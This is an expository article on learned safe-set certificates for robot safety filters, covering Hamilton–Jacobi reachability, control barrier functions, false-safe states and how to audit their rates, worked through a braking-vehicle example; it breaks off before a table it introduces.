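# False-safe states and other failures of learned safe-set certificates

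## What a learned safe-set certificate must satisfy

A safe-set certificate is a function that takes the state of a controlled system, such as a robot's position and speed, and returns a number. The number is negative if no permitted control can keep the system out of failure, and zero or positive otherwise. Control engineers build these functions into safety filters, which sit between a controller and the actuators, pass harmless commands through and change the others. One filter can supervise a planner, a learned policy or a human operator without changing them. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that the filter's guarantee is only as reliable as its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set.

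Computing the exact function is feasible only for small systems, so for larger ones researchers train a neural network to approximate it, and the network will be wrong somewhere. If it returns a negative number at a safe state (a false-unsafe state), the robot brakes unnecessarily. The more serious error is the false-safe state, where the output is zero or positive although failure has become unavoidable. A filter that relies on such an output lets the system continue past the last point at which it could have avoided failure.

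### A state can be collision-free and already lost

Consider a vehicle at distance $d$ from a wall, approaching at speed $v$. A controller sets the acceleration $u$, which can reach 2 m/s² in either direction:

$$\dot d=-v,\qquad \dot v=u,\qquad |u|\le 2.$$

Full braking from speed $v$ takes $v/2$ seconds and covers $v^2/4$ metres, which is 4 m at 4 m/s. A vehicle approaching the wall can therefore avoid it exactly when $d\ge v^2/4$. If the vehicle is moving away, any $d\ge 0$ is safe.

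Now put it 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s. It has hit nothing yet. But one second of full braking brings it to the wall still moving at 2 m/s, and no other permitted input does better. The *constraint function* $c(x)$ measures the present margin to failure, which here is just $d$, or 3 m. The *value function* $V(x)$ measures the worst margin the vehicle will meet from now on under the best control:

$$V=d-\tfrac{v^2}{4}\ \text{ for } v\ge 0,\qquad V=d\ \text{ for } v<0.$$

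At 3 m and 4 m/s, $V$ equals −1 because the vehicle needs one metre more than it has. States with $c<0$ make up the failure set. States with $V\ge 0$ make up the true safe set, and the rest form the backward reachable tube, named for the method of finding it by running the dynamics backward from failure. A distance sensor alone can detect the failure set. A certificate is meant to exclude the other part of the tube, where the vehicle has not collided but can no longer avoid a collision.

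### The equation behind the value function

For a general system $\dot x=f(x,u,w)$ with control $u$ and disturbance $w$, the value with $\tau$ seconds remaining is

$$V(x,\tau)=\inf_{w}\,\sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{0\le s\le \tau} c(x(s)).$$

The controller tries to make the smallest margin along the trajectory as large as possible, and the disturbance, which may react to the control but not anticipate it, tries to make it small. Solving this game separately from every state would be hopeless. Dynamic programming replaces it with a local condition, the Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality:

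$$\min\big\{\,H(x,\nabla V)-\partial_\tau V,\ \ c(x)-V\,\big\}=0,\qquad V(x,0)=c(x).$$

The Hamiltonian $H(x,p)=\max_u\min_w\, p\cdot f(x,u,w)$, taken at $p=\nabla V$, is the fastest rate at which permitted control can raise the value under the worst disturbance. Both terms in the braces must be non-negative, and at least one must be zero. The term $c-V$ keeps the value from exceeding the present margin. Where $V<c$, the smallest margin is still to come and the other term must be zero, so the best control can maintain the margin $V$ but not improve it. Many papers instead use a time $t$ that runs forward to a final time, which turns $-\partial_\tau V$ into $+\partial_t V$.

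One can check the braking vehicle by hand. Its value with $\tau$ seconds remaining is $d-v\tau+\tau^2$ for $\tau\le v/2$ and $d-v^2/4$ after that. While $\tau\le v/2$, the slopes with respect to $d$ and $v$ are $1$ and $-\tau$, so $H=-v+2\tau$, which equals $\partial_\tau V$ as required. The value also depends on the horizon. From 3 m and 4 m/s, it is 0 over one second and −1 over two.

As the horizon grows, the time derivative goes to zero, leaving the stationary form $\min\{H(x,\nabla V),\,c-V\}=0$. For the approaching vehicle, the slopes are $1$ and $-v/2$, and full braking gives exactly $H=-v+v=0$, which will matter below. The value function in this example is smooth, but most have kinks, where the slope jumps, and satisfy the equation only in a weaker sense, as viscosity solutions.

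### Two ways to filter a command

The simplest filter passes every command while $V$ is comfortably positive and switches near $V=0$ to the best evasive input, the $u$ that attains the maximum in $H$. For the vehicle this means full braking, because $V$ decreases as speed increases. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) notes that this is enough in principle, since a system that starts outside the tube can use any control until it reaches the boundary, where it must apply the safety control. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) warns that in practice switching can make the motion jerky and is sensitive to errors in the computed gradient.

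The alternative limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a continuously differentiable function $h$ for which, at every state with $h(x)\ge 0$, some permitted input satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero; most people take $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, and at $h=0$ it may not fall at all. When the input enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is a linear inequality in $u$, and a small quadratic program, the CBF-QP, can find the permitted input closest to the nominal command:

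$$\min_{u\in U}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0.$$

With $h=V$ and $\gamma=1$ per second, the constraint at 4 m/s is $u\le -2+h/2$. The driver may use full throttle at 12 m from the wall. At 8 m the vehicle may coast but not accelerate, at 6 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at 4 m it must brake at the full 2 m/s². A switching filter would not intervene on a vehicle holding 4 m/s until it was 4 m from the wall, and would then require full braking immediately.

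Plain distance does not work as a barrier here. With $h=d$, the left side of the condition is $-v$, which does not contain $u$, so braking has no immediate effect on it. More generally, according to *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), a barrier on obstacle distance may admit states that eventually lead to collision, and may also interfere with states that were never at risk.

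On the safe set, the value function satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is differentiable, for every choice of $\alpha$. This follows because the stationary equation gives $H\ge 0$, while $-\alpha(V)\le 0$ on that set. Choi and colleagues built the permitted rate of decay into the optimal-control problem by weighting future margins with $e^{\gamma s}$. The resulting function keeps the full safe set over the chosen horizon and is well suited to a quadratic program.

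Derajić lists three premises for a CBF-QP to keep a system safe. The barrier condition must hold under the real input limits, the QP must stay solvable along the trajectory, and the set $h\ge 0$ must contain no failure states. None of these premises requires $h$ to closely approximate $V$.

### Why people learn certificates

The standard numerical method stores $V$ on a grid over the state space. It starts from $V=c$, steps backward in time using finite differences for the gradient, and caps the result at $c$ after each step. The grid quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. For a three-variable pursuit problem, Bansal and Tomlin used a reference grid with 101 points per axis, or about a million points. The same resolution in six variables takes about $10^{12}$ points, so storing $V$ for a single instant takes about four terabytes at four bytes per point. Ganai, Gao and Herbert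 (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report six dimensions as the most that grid methods have handled in practice, and Derajić gives the usual limit as five or six state variables. A quadrotor model with orientation and angular rates has 13. Even a feasible grid solution holds only for the obstacles used to compute it, so a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves would need a new solution after each new observation.

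A network avoids the grid, and there are three main ways to train it.

**Minimizing the equation residual.** The DeepReach method of Bansal and Tomlin uses no precomputed values. It evaluates the variational inequality at random states and times and trains the network to bring the left side to zero, with a second penalty for deviating from $V=c$ when no time remains. The network uses sine activations because the loss contains derivatives, which ordinary piecewise-linear networks represent badly. Training begins at zero remaining time and slowly extends the horizon, so that correct values spread outward from the known ones. On the three-variable problem, after about 16 hours on one GPU, the volume of misclassified states was 0.43%; a nine-variable problem with three vehicles took 20 hours. Bansal and Tomlin offered no safety guarantee. Later versions build the terminal condition into the network's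 formula, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists others that add guidance from simulated optimal trajectories or train without gradients. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) gives a convergence theorem, but it provides little assurance about a finished network. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out that exact recovery requires the residual to vanish over the whole domain, which never happens in practice, and that the usual loss penalizes residuals of both signs equally. A network can therefore settle above the true value as easily as below it. They instead train toward a subsolution, a function whose residual errs only in the safe direction.

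**Regression on computed values.** A solver computes $V$ at many states, and the network is trained to fit those values. With regression alone, the network can be no more trustworthy than its targets. Derajić trained networks on grid solutions for many local obstacle maps, so that one network could handle new scenes. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) replaced the grid with a tree search. When the input enters the dynamics linearly and its limits form a polytope, an extreme input always attains the maximum in $H$, so the search tries only extreme inputs. For the braking vehicle these are −2 and +2, and twenty time steps give $2^{20}$, about a million, input sequences to compare. Larger problems need a pruned search. Because the labels are sparse, the method adds the residual of the stationary equation as a second loss. The residual would not be enough by itself, because any constant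 $a$ that lies below $c$ everywhere satisfies the stationary equation exactly. If the domain contains a failure state, such a constant is negative and classifies every state as unsafe.

**Penalizing barrier violations.** A third group of methods never computes $V$. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) describe the general method: sample states, measure how much the network violates each certificate condition, and minimize the average violation. In their satellite example, a spacecraft must stay neither too near nor too far from a target. They sampled 100,000 states and penalized a wrong sign on states labelled safe or unsafe, along with the amount by which the quadratic program had to relax its barrier constraint. (Their convention makes $h\le 0$ safe, the reverse of the one above.) This approach trains directly for the property a filter needs. However,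 many functions satisfy the barrier condition, including some with tiny safe sets, and a zero average violation over the samples does not rule out violations between them.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A low training loss in any of these methods is evidence about only one property of the certificate. Derajić distinguishes accurate values, an accurate set, accurate gradients, a valid barrier condition and continued feasibility of the controller. Continued feasibility means that the filter's or planner's optimization problem has a solution now and will still have one at every later update. Small changes to the braking vehicle's value function can make some of these properties fail while others still hold.

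If the learned value function has a constant error of 10 cm, $\hat V=V+0.1$, its values are still good and its gradients are perfect. The barrier condition also holds, since $H$ has not changed, and the quadratic program always has a solution. Yet every state with $V$ between −0.1 and 0 is now false-safe. At 4 m/s, the filter lets the vehicle come within 3.9 m of the wall before requiring full braking, so the vehicle hits the wall. The barrier condition keeps the state inside the learned safe set, but that set extends 10 cm into the wall. If the network can output only a non-negative correction that is subtracted from $c$, as in Derajić, no state inside the wall can count as safe, but an underestimated braking distance still produces false-safe states in front of it.

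Suppose a perfect classifier outputs +1 on every safe state and −1 on every other state. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the boundary, so inside the safe set the barrier constraint becomes $0\ge-\alpha(1)$. Every command satisfies this constraint, including full throttle, until the vehicle has crossed the boundary. A switching filter also fails, because the zero gradient gives it no evasive direction and the output doesn't indicate that the boundary is near.

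Gradients can also be wrong when the values and set look accurate. For example, no test of average value error would flag an added one-centimetre ripple, $0.01\sin(500v)$. But the slope with respect to speed, which should be −2 at 4 m/s, would then swing between −7 and +3 around that speed, and wherever it is positive the "best evasive input" is to accelerate. This ripple is exaggerated, but *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) shows severe rippling from a sine-activated network near a non-smooth safety boundary.

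Much smaller gradient errors are enough to break the barrier condition. For the approaching vehicle, the true $H$ is exactly zero, so the true value function satisfies the condition at the boundary with no margin. If the learned slope at 4 m/s is −1.9 instead of −2, full braking gives $H=-4+3.8=-0.2$, and close to the boundary no permitted input meets the constraint. Even a very accurate approximation of $V$ therefore does not guarantee a valid barrier unless the design adds some margin.

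A function can also be a valid barrier while estimating $V$ poorly. For an approaching vehicle, $d-v^2/2$ has the wrong slopes, and its safe set requires 8 m to stop from 4 m/s. It is still a valid barrier because it requires only half the available braking. All its errors are false-unsafe. An auditor who ranked certificates by value error would prefer the rippled function, whose error is one centimetre.

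Feasibility is easy to take for granted because, with a single barrier, an exact model and continuous updates, a valid condition guarantees that the CBF-QP always has a solution. Adding a second constraint can remove this guarantee, since two constraints may each be satisfiable alone but not together. For example, a following truck may rule out the hard braking that the first constraint requires. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats such conflicts between safety and actuator constraints. Choi and colleagues also mention a quadratic program that is solvable at each individual state but not persistently. Solvability is also little evidence of safety, because engineers commonly relax the barrier constraint with a penalized slack variable, which ensures that a solution always exists. Derajić notes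 that the invariance guarantee applies only while the slack is zero.

So each property needs its own test. The common failures of learned certificates differ in which property they violate first.

| Failure | In the braking example | Property it breaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training targets | A simulation stops before the impact, and its label is "safe" | Accurate values and set, even with a perfect fit |
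| Error at the boundary | A bias of 10 cm shifts the edge toward the wall | Accurate set |
| Kinks | The vehicle can also swerve left or right, and the slope jumps where the better choice changes | Accurate gradients |
| Missing coverage | Training speeds end at 5 m/s, and the vehicle arrives at 7 | Accurate values and set outside the data |
| Actuator limits | The barrier constraint demands braking at 3 m/s² | Valid barrier condition, then feasibility |
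| Sampling time and model error | At 4 m/s the vehicle covers 40 cm between updates 0.1 s apart | Barrier condition between updates, or on the real vehicle |

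## Counting false-safe states

Auditing a claimed safe set involves sampling states from some region, comparing the certificate's sign at each state with a reference verdict, and calculating disagreement rates. Papers differ on all of these steps, and the choice of denominator alone can change the reported rate for the same network more than tenfold.

Derajić and colleagues use definitions that suit a safety filter. Let $X$ be the box of states under test and $\hat S$ the part of it where the learned function is zero or positive. From each sampled state they simulate the system for a few seconds, always applying the permitted input that raises the learned function fastest, and record whether the trajectory enters the failure set. Such a simulated trajectory is a *rollout*. The results give a false-safe rate, a false-unsafe rate and an effective safe volume:

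$$\rho_{FS}=\frac{\text{failed rollouts from }\hat S}{\text{all rollouts from }\hat S},\qquad \rho_{FU}=\frac{\text{successful rollouts from }X\setminus\hat S}{\text{all rollouts from }X\setminus\hat S},$$

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\hat S)}{\mathrm{vol}(X)}\,(1-\rho_{FS}).$$

The effective safe volume is the share of the whole box that the certificate accepts and the rollouts confirm.

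An audit needs all three numbers because a useless certificate can do very well on any one of them. If it rejects nearly every state, its false-safe rate may be tiny. Adding 100 m to the exact value function of the braking vehicle creates the opposite problem. The evasive inputs stay correct and every state in an ordinary box counts as safe, so there are no false-unsafe errors and the effective safe volume is as large as it can be. Only the false-safe rate shows that the certificate is wrong. Some papers compare certificates by fixing one error and measuring the other. According to *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), a common choice is to tighten each certificate until its false-safe rate reaches a set level, such as 0.1%, and compare the remaining volumes.

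The certificate that overestimates $V$ by 10 cm is a moderate case. In a box with distances from 0 to 10 m and approach speeds from 0 to 5 m/s, the true safe set fills 79.2%, and the bias adds a strip of false-safe states that fills another 0.9%. The false-safe rate is therefore 0.9/80.1, or 1.1%, the false-unsafe rate is zero, and the effective safe volume is 79.2%.

### The choice of denominator

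If an auditor extends that box to 100 m, the false-safe rate drops to 0.09%, because the added states are far from the wall and the certificate classifies them all correctly. The vehicle still hits the wall from the same strip. The sampling region should therefore concentrate on states where the filter may have to act, and a published rate means little unless the limits of the box are given with it.

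Dividing by the truly unsafe states instead gives 4.4% for the same strip. Adding empty road no longer lowers this figure, but adding unsafe states that are easy to classify does. For example, extending the original box 10 m into the wall reduces it to 0.8%.

Givens and colleagues use the unsafe states as their denominator. In their Air6D test, a pursuer tries to collide with an evading aircraft within one second, and the state has six variables. Only the relative position and heading matter, so they could check 395,678 random states against a three-variable grid solution. Their DeepReach baseline accepts 1.23% of the unsafe states. The backward reachable tube fills 7.36% of the box, so these errors fill $0.0123\times0.0736\approx0.0009$ of it, or 0.09%. The baseline also rejects 0.32% of the safe states, which leaves about 92.4% of the box in its claimed safe set. The false-safe rate in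 the sense of Derajić and colleagues divides the same errors, about 360 sampled states, by this claimed safe set, which gives 0.09/92.4, or about 0.1%.

The reported overlap score confirms this reading. It divides the volume that the learned and true tubes share by the volume that they cover together. The shared part is $7.36\%\times(1-0.0123)=7.27\%$ of the box. Together the tubes cover the true 7.36% plus 0.30% of wrongly rejected states, which makes 7.66%. The ratio is 0.949, and the paper reports 0.950. If the 1.23% had been a share of the whole box, the overlap would have come out near 0.80. (The overlap score is a poor measure of safety in itself, since it penalizes both kinds of error equally. On Air6D it ranks DeepReach above the conservative network of Givens and colleagues, which accepts only 0.06% of the unsafe states.)

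Dividing by the unsafe states makes the certificate look worse than the false-safe rate does on Air6D, but better where safe states are rare. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues tested a quadrotor with 13 state variables that has to pass through a gate while keeping within speed limits. From most random starts, gravity makes it break a limit whatever it does, and their policy succeeds from only 4.8% of the box. Their reported false-positive rate of 0.14% is a share of all failed rollouts. These start from 95% of the box, so the errors fill about 0.13% of it. But the claimed safe set fills only 3.7% of the box, so roughly 3.5% of the states in it fail.

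| Certificate | Share of unsafe states accepted | Share of the box | Share of the claimed safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking vehicle, 10 cm bias, 10 m box | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepReach on Air6D (Givens and colleagues) | 1.23% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Quadrotor at a gate (Feng and colleagues), judged by rollouts | 0.14% | 0.13% | about 3.5% |

An engineer about to rely on a claim of safety needs the false-safe rate, which is in the last column. The quadrotor certificate has the highest false-safe rate of the three, even though it accepts the smallest share of unsafe states.

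Papers differ on whether an unsafe state that passes as safe is a false negative or a false positive. Givens and colleagues treat "unsafe" as the positive class, so for them it is a false negative, but for Feng and colleagues it is a false positive. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) introduces such errors as false negatives and then counts them as false positives in the same passage. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) report a "false safe rate" that is a share of the unsafe states. That term is plainer but doesn't specify the denominator, so it is best to write the whole fraction out in words.

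An earlier pair of metrics has a related weakness. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) measured *validity*, the share of all sampled states at which the barrier conditions hold, and *coverage*, the share that the certificate accepts. The conditions place no further requirements on rejected states, so every rejected state counts as valid. A certificate that rejects everything therefore has perfect validity, which is why the paper also reported coverage. During training, validity tended to rise as coverage fell. Dividing by the size of the claimed safe set avoids this problem because it leaves out rejected states.

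### Grid solutions as the reference

In low dimensions, a grid solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation can be used directly as the reference for whether a state is safe. Derajić and colleagues had such a solution for seven of their 15 systems, and none of those seven had more than four state variables. In higher dimensions, an exact check is possible if the system splits into small independent parts or, like Air6D, reduces to fewer variables.

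Grid solutions also have errors. A grid with 10 cm spacing can't reliably show whether a strip 10 cm wide is safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) allows for this by counting a claimed state as false-safe only if it is unsafe by more than the grid tolerance. Sometimes the solver's error is much larger than that tolerance. Feng and colleagues solved a four-variable game, in which a car avoids an adversarial pedestrian, both on a grid and with their network. They ran 20,000 rollouts with each solution's own policies. The grid solution indicated safety but the rollout failed in 1,569 cases, compared with 206 for the network. They attribute the grid's errors to sharp gradients, which arise because the car can change speed and the pedestrian can turn faster. An auditor should at least refine the grid and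 check whether the boundary moves before treating the grid solution as the truth.

### What a failed rollout proves

For most larger systems, rollouts are the only reference available. They test the certificate together with the policy derived from it, so when a rollout fails from a state claimed to be safe, either the state is unsafe or the learned gradient picked the wrong input from a safe state. For example, the braking vehicle can stop with 2 m to spare when it is 6 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. If a learned function is positive there but increases with speed, its policy accelerates into the wall. The crash adds to $\rho_{FS}$, although the state is not false-safe.

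Jang and Xiao could tell these cases apart for a simple steered car because they had both a grid solution and rollouts. For one DeepReach model, only 0.7% of the states classified as safe lay outside the reference safe set, but the model's own policy led to collisions from 13% of them. A better policy could therefore have avoided the great majority of these collisions.

Feng and colleagues' narrow-passage problem provides an extreme case of this. Two cars drive toward each other on a road that a stranded vehicle partly blocks, and both must reach their goals within eight seconds. One evaluation starts the cars at opposite ends of the road, at low speed and facing their goals. Feng and colleagues describe these starts as safe by construction. Their certificate accepts all of them, and their policy fails in 286 of 100,000 rollouts. Since there are no correctly rejected states, the false-positive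 rate is 286/(286 + 0), or 100%.

They blame the policy's execution over the long horizon rather than a severely over-optimistic value function. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they trained with a time step of 0.125 s instead of 0.05 s, the policy succeeded from 99.99% of 20,000 test states, which suggests that success was possible from nearly all the starting states.

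The same 286 failures make up 0.29% of the claimed set, which is a much better description. The original denominator is misleading, as the competing methods' results in that test show. A reinforcement-learning baseline accepted nearly every start, succeeded from only 3.5% of them, and had a false-positive rate of 99.97%. A DeepReach variant accepted no starts and had a false-positive rate of 0%. Dividing by the claimed set gives about 96% for the reinforcement-learning baseline and no defined rate for the DeepReach variant, whose claimed set is empty.

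An auditor can check whether a failed start was actually unsafe by searching for another control sequence that survives from it. If the search finds one, the state is safe over that horizon, at least in the model and under that disturbance, and the policy is at fault. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove the state unsafe, because it may have missed a manoeuvre that works. Jang and Xiao built the reference set for a ten-variable quadrotor this way, including a state if at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. Vamsi and colleagues got their reference labels from 22 backup manoeuvres. Such references can omit states that an untried manoeuvre would save, and an auditor who treats one as the true safe set will then count too many false-safe states.

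A weak policy distorts the false-unsafe rate in the opposite direction. Derajić points out that this rate is also low when the policy fails from most of the rejected states, so a low value alone doesn't show that the claimed set is nearly as large as it could be. In the pendulum test of Derajić and colleagues, networks trained on the equation residual alone had a false-unsafe rate of 0.00%, although four of the five rejected every state. Rollouts with another network had confirmed that at least 22% of the same box was safe, but those four networks had no usable gradient for keeping the pendulum's state in the box.

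### What a successful rollout proves

A rollout succeeds if one policy avoids failure over one horizon, against whatever disturbance the simulation applied. A short rollout can end before a collision. Starting 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the braking vehicle is still 21 cm away after 0.9 seconds, so a rollout of that length would count as a success even though collision is certain. The result also depends on the policy. Derajić notes that rollouts under the learned function's own evasive policy do not assess the deployed filter, which solves a CBF-QP with a slack variable.

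The disturbance is easier to overlook. Suppose wind can add or remove up to 0.5 m/s² of acceleration. Against a steady tailwind, the vehicle can brake at only 1.5 m/s², so it needs 5.3 m to stop from 4 m/s. If it starts at 5.2 m and the simulation picks a new random wind every half second, the gusts largely cancel and nearly every rollout stops in time. The state is still false-safe if the certificate is supposed to hold against the worst wind.

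*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses random disturbances of this sort, redrawn every half second. Its 4,000 rollouts, each in a different obstacle map, included two failures and no collisions. This is good evidence about random disturbances but weak evidence about an adversary. The choice of disturbance can change the collision rate considerably. In one test by Givens and colleagues, an aircraft using a DeepReach filter collided in 3.4% of runs against a pursuer that steered straight at it and in 9.8% against a learned adversary, which itself only approximates the worst case. All these runs began in states that the grid solution had confirmed as safe.

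### How many samples are enough

Suppose $n$ independent rollouts from the claimed set all succeed. If the true failure rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ rollouts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Ten thousand rollouts without a failure therefore support a rate below about 0.03%, and supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million.

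When some rollouts fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the largest failure rate consistent with the count. With two failures, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, so the bound for 4,000 rollouts is 0.16%. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reports 0.48% for this case because it uses a much higher confidence level, about 99.9999% by calculation. Splitting the maps by number of obstacles raises the bound to as much as 1.66% because each group contains fewer maps.

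For a false-safe rate, $n$ counts only rollouts that start in the claimed set. If that set fills 3.7% of the box, as it does for the quadrotor at the gate, 100,000 uniform draws give about 3,700 such rollouts, and even if none of them fails, the bound on the rate is only 0.08%. Derajić and colleagues instead balance the sample, drawing states until about half lie inside the claimed set and half outside. Each error rate uses only one of the halves, so the balancing doesn't bias it. They estimate the volume of the claimed set from the uniform draws before balancing.

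The trials must also be independent. States along one trajectory are correlated, so they don't count as separate trials, and many starts in one obstacle map give little evidence about other maps. An engineer who keeps adjusting a certificate until it passes needs fresh test states for the final count. Even then, the bound applies only to the average false-safe rate over the sampling distribution. It may not hold in operation, because a filter that lets the robot work close to the boundary will put it there far more often than uniform sampling does.

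Sampling more heavily near the boundary makes rare false-safe states easier to find. In the braking example with the 100 m box, 10,000 uniform draws from the claimed set would hit the false-safe strip about nine times. In the 10 m box, states with a learned value between 0 and 0.5 m make up 6.1% of the claimed set, and about 19% of them are false-safe, so an auditor who samples this band finds one almost immediately. To get the false-safe rate for the whole claimed set, the auditor weights each band's rate by the band's share of the volume. The rest of the claimed set contains no false-safe states, so the overall rate is $0.061\times0.19$, which matches the earlier 1.1% up to rounding.

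The boundary also matters because, if the claimed set contains no failure states, a trajectory that starts inside it can fail only after crossing the boundary. So if every state on the boundary is safe, every state inside is too. The boundary here includes any place where the claimed set meets the limits of the training box. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applies boundary sampling to an estimated region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller can bring the system back to equilibrium. With a grid spacing of 0.05 and model parameters varied by 5%, the test found no false-safe states. The paper notes that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee, since errors can lie between the points. A finite boundary test also can't replace samples from the interior, where a network may be wrong in places its training data never covered.

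### Training seeds and empty claimed sets

Retraining the same network from a different random seed can produce a very different certificate. Givens and colleagues trained their conservative network five times on Air3D, the three-variable version of their pursuit problem. Four of the networks accepted no unsafe states in the test. The five networks accepted 0.09% of the unsafe states on average, so the fifth must have accepted about 0.45%, twice the DeepReach average of 0.22%. The mean and standard deviation describe the training method, so the particular network that the robot will run needs its own audit.

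Five seeds are also very few. Even if all five networks had been clean, the exact upper bound on the share of future training runs that produce a bad network would be $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. The $3/n$ approximation is too crude for such a small sample. Anyone who retrains a certificate after changing the vehicle or obstacle model should repeat the audit.

Some training runs end with no claimed safe states. The false-safe rate is then 0/0, which is undefined, and recording it as zero would give a perfect score to a certificate that identifies no safe states. Derajić and colleagues leave such runs out of the average false-safe rate and enter them as zero in the average effective safe volume. This is reasonable, but the average false-safe rate may then rest on very few networks, so the number of empty runs should be reported with it. In the pendulum test, the average was 100% for training on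 the residual alone, and that figure came from the only one of five networks that had accepted any states.

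## Training targets that label unsafe states safe

A network that fits its training targets perfectly also reproduces their errors. Suppose an engineer labels states of the braking vehicle by simulating one second of full braking. A vehicle that starts 3.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s travels 3 m in that second, so 0.5 m remains and the state is labeled "safe". But it is still moving at 2 m/s and hits the wall 0.3 seconds later. The true value is −0.5 m, and a network trained on the label of +0.5 m won't learn it, even with more parameters or longer training.

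### Simulations that stop too early

With a look-ahead of $T$ seconds and an approach speed above $2T$, the label is $d-vT+T^2$, while the true value is $d-v^2/4$. The label is therefore too high by

$$\left(\frac v2-T\right)^2.$$

For $T=1$ the error is 1 m at 4 m/s and 16 m at 10 m/s. It disappears once $T$ reaches the braking time $v/2$. The truncated label never understates the margin, because simulating for longer can't raise the smallest margin found so far. Derajić and colleagues give a general condition for systems without such a formula. The truncated label is exact if the best trajectory within the look-ahead can continue forever without its margin falling below the minimum already reached. A vehicle that has stopped short of the wall meets this condition.

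VertexCBF labels come from a tree search over extreme inputs, which adds two other errors. Pruning the tree may discard the best manoeuvre, which lowers the label. The search also holds the speed constant during each simulation step, which adds $v\,\Delta t/2$ to the braking vehicle's stopping distance, or 0.2 m at 4 m/s with steps of 0.1 s and 0.8 m with steps of 0.4 s. Both errors make the braking vehicle's labels too cautious.

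Longer steps extend the search further ahead without adding computation, which depends on the number of steps and not on their length. Derajić and colleagues measured the trade-off on a model of an underwater vehicle with 12 state variables that must stay inside a tunnel 4 m wide. They fixed the search at 40 steps and 800 retained trajectories, varied only the step length, and trained three networks from scratch for each length.

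| Step | Look-ahead | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Effective safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 0.8 s | 3.94% | 2.88% | 34.0% |
| 0.05 s | 2 s | 0.63% | 3.12% | 35.4% |
| 0.1 s | 4 s | 1.15% | 2.16% | 35.6% |
| 0.2 s | 8 s | 1.18% | 3.22% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 s | 16 s | 0.51% | 7.02% | 31.7% |

The shortest look-ahead is shorter than the vehicle's braking time, and its false-safe rate is six times the rate with steps of 0.05 s. A rough calculation from the published mass, thrust and drag suggests why two seconds is nearly enough. A vehicle drifting sideways at 2 m/s and braking with only its side thrusters needs about 3.5 s and 2.8 m to stop. It still has 1.5 m to travel after 0.8 s, but only 0.4 m after 2 s. Steps as long as 0.4 s make the simulation too coarse, and the claimed safe set shrinks.

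Derajić and colleagues chose a step of 0.1 s, which gives the largest effective safe volume. An engineer more worried about false-safe states might prefer 0.05 s, which loses almost no volume and roughly halves the false-safe rate. With shorter steps, a long look-ahead requires more steps, and the search must then retain more trajectories. In a pendulum test against a grid solution, labels from longer searches stayed accurate only if the number of retained trajectories also grew.

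### An equation that constants satisfy

Training on the stationary equation needs no labels, but any constant $a$ that never exceeds $c$ also satisfies the equation. A constant has zero slope, so $H=0$ whatever the dynamics are, and the smaller of $H$ and $c-a$ is also zero. A network can therefore reach zero loss without learning anything about braking. When the training box contains failure states, the constant must be negative, so the certificate rejects every state. But if the box begins at the wall, $c=d$ is never negative, so $a=0$ satisfies the equation and the certificate accepts every state, including 5 m/s at one centimetre from the wall.

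Approximate solutions can be just as bad. On the box that begins at the wall, the function $\hat V=0.01\,d$ has Hamiltonian $-0.01v$, and its mean squared residual for speeds from 0 to 5 m/s is only 0.0008. This function also accepts every state. Scaling the distance $d$ down by a factor of 100 cuts the loss by a factor of 10,000 without moving the zero boundary.

The time-dependent equation has no constant solutions, because its solution must equal $c$ when no time remains. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* builds this condition into the network and trains backward from it in short time windows. The solution from each window is the starting condition for the next, so its errors can spread. To limit this, Feng and colleagues recalibrate each window against rollouts before freezing it, with extra weight on states that the network labels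 safe but the rollout shows to be unsafe.

To test how much labels help with the stationary equation, Derajić and colleagues compared networks trained on the equation alone with networks trained on tree-search labels on 15 systems. Both methods used the same architecture, training settings and rollout test, and each was run with five seeds per system. The table shows nine of the systems. A double integrator is a point mass with commanded acceleration, like the braking vehicle. A Dubins car moves at constant speed and can only steer.

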